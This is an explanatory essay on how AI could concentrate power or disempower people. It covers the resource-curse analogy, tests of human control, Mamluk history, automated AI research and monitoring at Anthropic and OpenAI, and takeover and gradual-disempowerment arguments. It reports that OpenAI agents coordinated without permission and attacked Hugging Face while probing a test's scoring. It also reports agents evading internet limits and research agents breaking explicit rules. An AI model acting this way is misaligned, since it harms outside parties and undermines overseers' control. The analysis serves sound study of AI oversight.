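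Property would also protect some people, since workers can own houses, shares and pensions. A worker who owned an average portion of the country's property would gain far more from it than she lost in wages. But few people own that much. In the United States, for example, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies would lose their reasons to invest in people once AI did the work. States build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies pay high salaries to keep skilled staff. An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, stresses that "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. Its main concern, which includes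 but goes beyond inequality among people, is that society would have less reason to care about people as it came to depend more on capital.

Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil or minerals doesn't need educated taxpayers. The Intelligence Curse says that oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi state's revenue and 30% of Norway's. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would take a rise towards Saudi levels, caused by taxes on AI companies, as a sign that the curse had begun.

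Oil states differ greatly, however, in how much their people benefit. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

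Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger of revolt. Oman's ruler had faced a serious rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s, so he had a strong reason to keep his people content. Drago and Laine doubt that the danger of revolt would have the same effect on a ruler with advanced AI. Surveillance could expose a rebellion early, autonomous drones could defeat it, and the ruler could withdraw any concessions once the danger passed.

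Norway is the best evidence that votes can protect people. It had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine accept this and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but they warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway.

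Even oil-rich Norway does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its people. It still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegian nurses, engineers and soldiers. A sufficiently advanced AI system could staff a ministry and patrol a street, which an oil company can't do. Oil also runs out, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train their people.

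Scholars also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect depends on who collects the money. AI income would make a government less dependent on its citizens if it went to the state, and would make the companies stronger against the government if they kept it.

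Another objection is that AI, unlike oil, gives its owners no steady income, because competitors keep producing better or cheaper models. If they undercut each other, most of the gains go to customers. This is a good reason to doubt that AI companies will take most of the world's income. But competition would not restore wages, because cheaper AI also competes with workers. Some of the gains would go to owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or chips, so people with neither property nor wages would depend on someone else for their share.

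Some jobs may survive because customers want a person. Most parents, for instance, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. That goes too far, since voters could fund them and rich people would pay for tutors. But those tutors would have very little leverage, because thousands of unemployed people would be competing for the same places in rich households.

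### What democracy has depended on

Von Knebel applies the same reasoning to democracy as a whole. On this account, rulers extended the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Democracies then lasted because they tended to be richer, to win wars and to handle information better than dictatorships. Large-scale automation could weaken each of these conditions.

The evidence for some of these advantages of democracy is stronger than for others. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. But studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and their good record in war may come partly from choosing wars they expect to win. If democracies never gained much from being more innovative, they wouldn't lose much if automated research removed that advantage.

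Von Knebel argues that AI could fix an old weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from Moscow, but a central AI system might be able to. It would help less when frightened people tell their superiors what they want to hear. Cameras and sensors could replace some of those reports, but they can't show what factory managers would have invented if they had been free to try.

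Inequality is the most direct threat in von Knebel's account. The rich accept democracy more easily when voters can't take much from them. In the example above, a 25% tax on owners would cost them 10 before automation and 60 afterwards, so they would have much more reason to resist it. They would also need the voters less by then, and if they blocked the tax, inequality would grow further.

Owners who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them out. Data centres, like oil wells, are hard to move, but a company can copy a trained model to another country in hours, so it is uncertain whether owners of AI would fear voters enough to oppose democracy. If they could leave easily, they might tolerate elections, but voters would struggle to tax them.

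Von Knebel thinks the most stable result might resemble a Gulf monarchy, where the government provides services in return for obedience and many people support it. Such a government could keep people comfortable while leaving them no way to object if it stopped providing for them.

In existing democracies, constitutions, courts, parties and habits can protect rights even when rulers no longer have a reason to grant them. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent and its history too complicated for firm conclusions. But the paper cites a worrying finding that once a democracy starts to become more autocratic, only about one in five avoids breaking down completely. Wealth makes this process less likely to start but does not stop it once it has.

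80,000 Hours adds that elections held every few years may be too slow to control a government if AI changes the economy in months. It also says AI could help voters by making government more transparent and letting officials find out much more often what people want.

### Signs so far

Nothing close to this has happened to wages or employment in general, but young workers may be an early exception. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations was stable or growing.

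One would expect this pattern if AI could do a beginner's tasks but not an expert's, though it does not prove that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to account for these changes by comparing workers within the same firms. The Yale Budget Lab, which looked at the whole American labour market a few weeks later, found no clear disruption since ChatGPT appeared.

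Companies' use of AI was rising quickly from a low level in 2025. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. A shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a company that has automated a whole department both count as a yes, so the survey doesn't measure how many workers firms still need. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 figures may understate its present effect.

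Forecasts of full automation vary with the wording of the question. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Workers could lose much of their leverage well before either date, because employers can bargain harder once they can replace most of their staff.

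In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance as well.

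These numbers summarise experts' beliefs, and the study counts very different events as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and a worldwide collapse of democracy. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, these are not equally bad, and two experts who gave the same probability may have imagined different events. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. In the experts' estimates, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without extra precautions. With those precautions, only five stayed above 10%, including power centralisation.

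## When delegated work becomes the machine's own power

A ruler who replaces his soldiers and clerks with machines no longer has to bargain with those people, but he now depends on the machines. Their power counts as his while he can direct them, but not once he can't change what they do, even if they happen to keep doing what he would have wanted.

### Four tests

The four tests below break effective control into questions that evidence can answer, and add a question about obedience. They do not come from any published work.

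1. Goal: who decides what the system is for, and can they change it?
2. Overruling: can someone notice a bad decision and block or reverse it before it does its damage?
3. Replacement: can they switch to another system, or do without one, at a cost they would accept?
4. Compliance: if they order the system to stop or change course, will it?

Replacement and compliance can each make up for the lack of the other. A king can tolerate a disobedient guard if he can dismiss it tomorrow, and an irreplaceable guard if it always obeys, but he is in trouble if the guard is both irreplaceable and disobedient. Compliance is also the hardest of the four to check, because nobody knows whether a guard would obey an unwelcome order until someone gives one.

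| System | Goal | Overruling | Replacement | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The user, for every sum | Easy | Costs a few pounds | Always |
| Airliner's autopilot | Pilots choose course and height | Usually, but seconds can matter | Pilots can fly by hand | Yes, barring a fault |
| Trading algorithm | The firm | Not trade by trade | Another program, yes; human traders, hardly | Yes, once someone switches it off |
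| AI agent running a research project | People choose the question, the agent many of the steps | Depends on how much people read | Another model, yes; people, at a growing cost | Mostly, with lapses |

A calculator does arithmetic far better than its owner but has no power over her, so skill alone doesn't give a machine power.

Losing control of a machine for a few minutes can be fatal, but the machine holds power only if people can't get control back afterwards. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software reacting to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The pilots were allowed to overrule this software, which was separate from the autopilot, but the first crew didn't know it existed and both crews had only minutes to act. The software still gained no power over the airlines. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, and Boeing had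 to change the software before the planes could carry passengers again.

Trading firms have a different problem, because they can replace a machine only with another machine. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation made Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, send millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, because its staff needed that long to find the fault. Knight could remove the bad program, but it couldn't have gone back to human traders without losing most of its business to faster rivals. People in this position still have power over each machine, since they choose which one to use. But they can no longer do without machines, which makes them more dependent on the machines' suppliers.

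### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

Human soldiers have turned delegated force into power of their own, most famously in Egypt in 1250. The sultan, al-Salih Ayyub, had reason to distrust free soldiers. Most of his troops had deserted him in 1239, the year before he took the throne, but his slave soldiers had stayed. As sultan he bought perhaps a thousand more, mostly young Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry, and then freed them but kept them in his service. Such soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". They had no relatives or land in Egypt and owed him their careers, and they stayed loyal for as long as he lived.

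In June 1249 Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army, and in November the sultan died. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death and ran the war with his commanders. The Mamluks stopped the French at Mansura in February 1250 and helped to capture Louis in April. By then the sultan's son, Turanshah, had arrived from northern Mesopotamia and begun giving offices to the men he had brought. On 2 May the Mamluks killed him and put Shajar al-Durr on the throne. About three months later, a Mamluk commander named Aybak married her and took her place. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

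By the four tests, al-Salih set the goals and his Mamluks complied, but he could no longer easily replace them. No other force near Cairo was as good, and he was fighting an invasion. This did him no harm while they obeyed. His son then discovered that they had been loyal to al-Salih, not to his office or family. The son began to replace them slowly and openly while they were still the strongest force within reach, which gave them a reason to kill him and time to do it.

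The dynasty's relatives in Syria tried to retake Egypt in 1251 but failed, partly because some of their own slave soldiers changed sides during the battle. By then the Mamluks were buying and training their own recruits, so no outsider could decide who the next generation would obey.

Some of this also applies to AI. People can become dependent on a system without noticing, because a system that works well gives them no reason to ask what they would do without it. An AI system trained to obey one leader may not obey his lawful successor. People will find it much harder to recover control over AI if AI systems build and train the next generation without them.

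Other parts of the comparison don't carry over to AI. The Mamluks wanted money, rank and safety, and Turanshah threatened all of these. It is still uncertain whether AI systems have lasting aims of their own. Developers also have means of control that al-Salih lacked. They can keep logs of what an AI agent writes and does, test copies of it under invented conditions, retrain it and cut off the computers it runs on. On the other hand, there were only about a thousand of these Mamluks, and they quarrelled. In 1254 Aybak had their leading commander murdered, and many of the rest fled abroad. Copies of one AI system might number in the tens of thousands and have far fewer reasons to quarrel.

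Egypt is also an extreme case. In the 9th century, Turkish guards killed several caliphs in what is now Iraq but left the dynasty in place. The janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's slave infantry, overthrew Osman II in 1622 and put one of his relatives on the throne. In both empires the soldiers gained a veto over the ruler without taking his title. If power did pass to AI systems, it might be more likely to happen this way, with presidents and directors still signing every decision but not daring to go against the systems they rely on.

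### How much AI research people have delegated

AI companies now use AI to build AI, so their research departments are the best place to look for something like the Mamluks' control over their own recruitment.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level automation scale, AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The Business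 Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share of work Claude led at 1% in March, so nearly all of the increase took five months.

The figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages and, according to its announcement, used its own models to make the ratings. Epoch AI describes the list of tasks behind the scale as a first attempt. The index also measures how much work is done but reflects little of its importance. Deciding which model to build next may take a few people a few days and matter more than thousands of debugging tasks.

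Even the 26% counts as work that people direct under the goal test, because a person writes the prompt and supervises. An AL5 system would fail that test for the task in question, and would probably also fail the overruling test if nobody looked at its solution before it went into use.

OpenAI's figures describe a similar stage. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that someone in its research organisation worked. Before June the agents had worked less in total than the people had. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the count leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

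High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the company says people still set its priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. That may change. OpenAI's current "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says this system would work under human supervision, but the supervisors would be judging research questions they had not chosen.

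People mostly step in because an agent is stuck or has gone wrong, so the number of interventions does not directly measure control. As agents improve, people will have fewer occasions to look at what the agents are doing. A falling number could therefore mean better tools, weaker supervision, or quite possibly both.

### Handing over a whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with an entire research project. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model,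 and processors for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get trapped in errors they could not resolve. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible, ambitious hypotheses, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

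The agents also broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how many pages to write. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to drift, meaning that agents follow instructions less closely as a long task goes on. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. So a system can fail the compliance test without having any purpose of its own. The outcome also complicates the goal test, because the researchers chose the questions but the agents ended up answering easier ones, and no person had decided that they should.

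Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions, but developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most AI development is raising a known score, which agents already do well, a company could delegate much of it before its agents could write a decent paper.

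### Whether people could take the work back

At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to roughly

1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000

Another system goes through the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Humans receive about 50 of these, or one in 2,000.

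No team of people could check a billion decisions in a month, so some arrangement like this is probably unavoidable. But it means people have delegated most of the overruling too. Anthropic's ability to stop a bad action in time depends mainly on whether its monitors recognise it, and nobody can tell from the number of blocked actions how many bad ones got through.

People remain a bottleneck where agents have to wait for them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in a study Anthropic published in October of its own staff, agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything the interactive sessions produced could take more than half the working week. Staff in that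 position will be tempted to approve work they have only skimmed, but waiting for their input is a safeguard only if they understand what they are being asked.

If Anthropic distrusted its newest model, it could easily put its agents back on an older one. Giving the work back to people would be much harder, and some recent evidence lets us guess how much harder.

The evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributes about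 80% of the speed-up to AI. Taking the central figures, and counting the old pace as 1, the pace without that contribution would be

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

So Anthropic would slow down by about 40%. That would be painful but survivable, unless its rivals kept their agents.

This is a rough guess built on uncertain estimates, and it probably understates the cost of a sudden change. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, so the engineers would be taking over a lot of code that none of them had written. The company is also training fewer beginners, who fell from 27% of its technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. Its use of AI may not be the only cause, since Anthropic was also growing and reorganising. But today's beginners are the people who would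 have to check or replace AI systems in ten years.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on one outside group's judgement about a company that was about to sell shares.

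### Agents that went beyond their authority

The most serious compliance failure so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR examined the agents' records for its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

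METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than steal the answers. That is no evidence that the agents wanted power. But it shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission and harm an outside company while pursuing something trivial.

People also found out too late to overrule the agents. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

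Other incidents were smaller or harder to interpret. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so the breaches are stronger evidence of careless delegation than of disobedience. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Business Times. On 20 September one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026).

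After each of the larger incidents, the developers halted some of their work. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the computing service on which it trained its agents, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the training run involved and announced a much wider pause that covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

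These pauses are good evidence that the companies still had the kind of control that matters most for power. They could stop their systems, they lost weeks but not their businesses by doing so, and OpenAI's account of the July shutdown describes no resistance from the agents. The shutdown also did not depend on the agents' willingness to comply, because a company that controls the computers can switch them off, and the Mamluks' masters never had a comparable power over their soldiers.

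But these systems were the easiest to stop, because they ran on computers that the developers controlled, mostly in training or tests, and few outsiders yet relied on them. A hospital or an army that had rebuilt its work around such agents would find a two-week stoppage much harder to bear. The July shutdown also came only after OpenAI knew something had gone wrong. If the victims had been less observant, the agents might have carried on for longer.

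OpenAI's figures also show how narrow a restriction on one system can be. On 7 August, the company found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and limited where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power had gone to training other models, and the total hardly changed.

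## How the balance could pass from humans to machines

Power passes from humans to machines only if people lose control over the systems that run companies, armies and governments, and can't get it back. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could take processors away from one model and give them to others because it controlled all of them. AI systems might seize control, or people might keep delegating work until they can no longer take it back.

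### Takeover

The argument for an AI takeover has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal.
2. Developers will fail to give some of these systems the goals they intended.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems will seek it.
4. They will succeed, because they will be numerous and more capable than people, and people will already have put them in charge of a great deal.
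5. Humans will lose power as a result.

Much of the debate, including Dung's argument, is about whether AI systems will seek power and win it. Bales thinks the last premise has had too little attention.

The broader a system's goal, the more power it can use. In Bales's example, a stock-trading system that has to advise on a single trade within the next minute has little use for power, while one that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no deadline, can always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped, and he thinks nobody yet knows whether AI systems will develop such goals.

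Modest goals can also cause trouble, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. But wanting to know how a test is scored gives a system no reason to govern anyone after the test is over. Bales considers two exceptions. Many systems with modest goals might agree to seize control together and share the benefits if it were easy enough. Or a very large number of them might each take a few resources until too little was left for people.

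Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range of capability in which an AI system is strong enough to control people and still has a reason to. The zone may not exist, because any system that could control humanity might already be too capable to need people or fear them. If it does exist and AI improves gradually, AI will presumably pass through it, but a system might then outgrow the zone and leave people alone. Whether a system is in the zone makes no difference if it takes the resources that people live on.

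People would also fight back against a system that attacked them, using whatever AI they still controlled. That AI might be weaker than the attacker, but it would narrow the gap in power. A system might therefore do better by paying people for their work, just as countries often do better by trading than by going to war. People could still end up under its economic influence, but showing that this amounted to disempowerment would take a further argument.

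Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether humans will lose power to AI, but he does not think all ten must be true for that to happen. The most radical outcomes are plausible mainly if AI is vastly more capable than people and has goals it can never fully satisfy. Bales accepts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case is relatively strong if they are right to expect such AI.

Bales regards the matter as unsettled, and his analysis is most useful for showing what evidence would bear on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues similarly that, for catastrophes in general, evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, a model that wins a mathematics prize supports the premise about capability, but is hardly evidence that its developers gave it the wrong goals.

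### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power to machines that never seek it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even steady, incremental progress in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present.
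2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit control, which comes from these systems' need for human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work, implicit control weakens, and the systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may also pursue whatever these systems already reward more ruthlessly than people do, even where it harms people.
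5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow.
6. People could therefore lose nearly all their influence, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The claim about implicit control is the most original. Colonel Kim Moon-sang could delay the troops in Seoul only because the army needed a person to approve their flights. People who work in ministries and factories also see a lot that voters and customers miss, and they care about some of it. A voter chooses between a few parties every few years, and a shopper can't see what a factory does with its waste. If AI did these workers' jobs, citizens would still have their votes and their money, but they would have to rely on them much more to influence governments and companies.

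AI could also remove the reluctance that keeps people from fully following bad incentives. A media company earns more when viewers can't stop watching. Some of its designers may feel uneasy about this and do a little less than they could to keep people watching. An AI system trained only to increase viewing time would have no such reluctance.

Humans could lose power to machines without anyone wanting that outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a financial firm uses AI to beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had a better strategy. Government officials find they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

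The balance could start to shift well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that unaided workers will probably first compete with people who work alongside AI. If these teams produced more, they would win the business even if their work reflected human values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people care about, even with a human involved in all of it.

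Cultures, too, have until now depended on people to survive, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have only a handful. Once machines do the work and spread the ideas, a harmful belief can survive without keeping its followers alive and productive.

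Each system can also weaken the others. Today a government can break up a monopoly, and journalists can expose a minister. If AI companies came to earn most of a country's income, they could lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that depended on their taxes would have reason to agree. They might also pay for most of the news and entertainment, which could make objections seem eccentric. The officials and journalists who would once have corrected failures in the economy would then depend on these companies for funding.

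### When a smaller share becomes a smaller amount

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative if people's share of influence shrinks, even if they are richer than ever. It becomes absolute if they can no longer get things they could get before, eventually including things they need.

Suppose people direct 90 of a country's 100 units of wealth, while AI systems outside anyone's effective control direct the other 10. The human part grows by 2% a year and the machine part by 20%.

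| Year | Directed by people | Directed by machines | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 30 years people have 81% more wealth than they started with, and they may be quite content. But if people and machines buy from the same electricity supply in proportion to their wealth, and that supply has grown from 100 units to 400, people would now get about 26 units, down from 90 at the start. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute when people have to outbid machines for something scarce, such as energy or land. A law that reserved enough of both for people could prevent this, if they still had the influence to pass it.

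### Owners, kings and officials

The example assumes that the machines' wealth no longer belongs to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, disputes this. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to their human owners. If machines did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Most people would lose influence because they own little, but the power would go to other humans.

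In the essay's view, the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either end like this or depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people did not intend. Its rough guess is that a future in which every human loses power to aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Someone who co-wrote the paper replied beneath the essay that owning shares or taxing AI works only while a state enforces property rights and collects the tax, so everything would depend more on the state. It may also be hard to spread savings across an economy that is changing radically. Another commenter added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were.

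The paper also expresses doubt that formal authority would continue to bring real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors go back to about the 13th century, when kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no such power.

This comparison may support the other side, because kings did not give up their power willingly at first. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II was deposed. As a reader of the essay pointed out, later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If AI followed that pattern, the transfer of power would look more like a takeover.

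The same discussion suggested a cultural cause that fits gradual disempowerment better. Most of the best writers in the 18th century were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them came to agree that the people should have more power. Similarly, AI systems that wrote nearly everything might persuade people to give up control. Unlike witty writers at that time, though, AI-written material will not be scarce. A group that paid for only 1% of it might make its share as engaging as the rest, so readers could choose the side they preferred.

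It is harder to decide whom a government's AI should obey. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up signing decisions they can't change. If it obeys the president personally, he gains far more power than the constitution gives him. Ministers might well foresee the first outcome and change the system's goals, but only if they could tell that something was wrong and had another way to run the ministry.

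Handing decisions to AI could also be the right choice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that once aligned AI is far more competent than people, insisting on human decisions would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. People who refused the AI's help in an epidemic, for example, might die needlessly. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems. By their definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A government could therefore let AI manage an epidemic and keep control, as long as it could take the job back.

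The two sides also set different standards for alignment. By the paper's standard, AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between the two without doing anything egregiously bad. Such AI could still contribute to gradual disempowerment. The essay treats such AI as much less worrying, and argues that AI would probably not stay only partly aligned for long. Millions of fast AIs doing research would either improve alignment or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, in which case the takeover argument would apply again.

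### Why rivals keep delegating

The most powerful people would have good reason to stop any process that was about to disempower them too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders could ask truthful AI systems where things were heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore asks why Trump, Xi and a few chief executives could not simply agree to keep control.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that people would keep control. Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100. If neither lets AI take over its planning, each gets 50. If only one delegates, it gets 80 because it acts faster, and its rival gets 20. If both delegate, each again gets 50. A side that delegates also loses the equivalent of 15 by giving up control.

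| What one side gets | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps people in charge | 50 | 20 |
| It delegates | 65 | 35 |

Each side gains 15 by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and end up with 35 each instead of 50. Neither would gain by going back alone, since it would then get 20. Both would still delegate as long as the loss of control took less than 30 from each side's payoff. People can easily underestimate that loss, because they see the extra speed at once but may take years to notice the loss of control.

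A shift of power among humans could cause a shift to machines. When AI becomes much more capable, one side can get ahead by delegating work to it, and the others follow to avoid losing, even when they can no longer check the work. A general whose staff need a day to make a plan will struggle against one whose AI needs a minute. Anthropic would have the same problem if it gave its research back to people while its rivals kept using AI agents.

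The essay's author replies that rivals like these deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each warns that it will delegate for good if the other ever does. Let *d* be how much a side values the next round compared with the present one. Restraint gives it 50 in every round, while delegating gives it 65 now and 35 in each later round. Restraint is better if

50 / (1 − *d*) > 65 + 35*d* / (1 − *d*)

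which is true when *d* is above 0.5. Two patient rivals could therefore keep people in charge without any outside authority. But each would have to see how much the other had delegated, and neither could be in a position to win for good in a single round.

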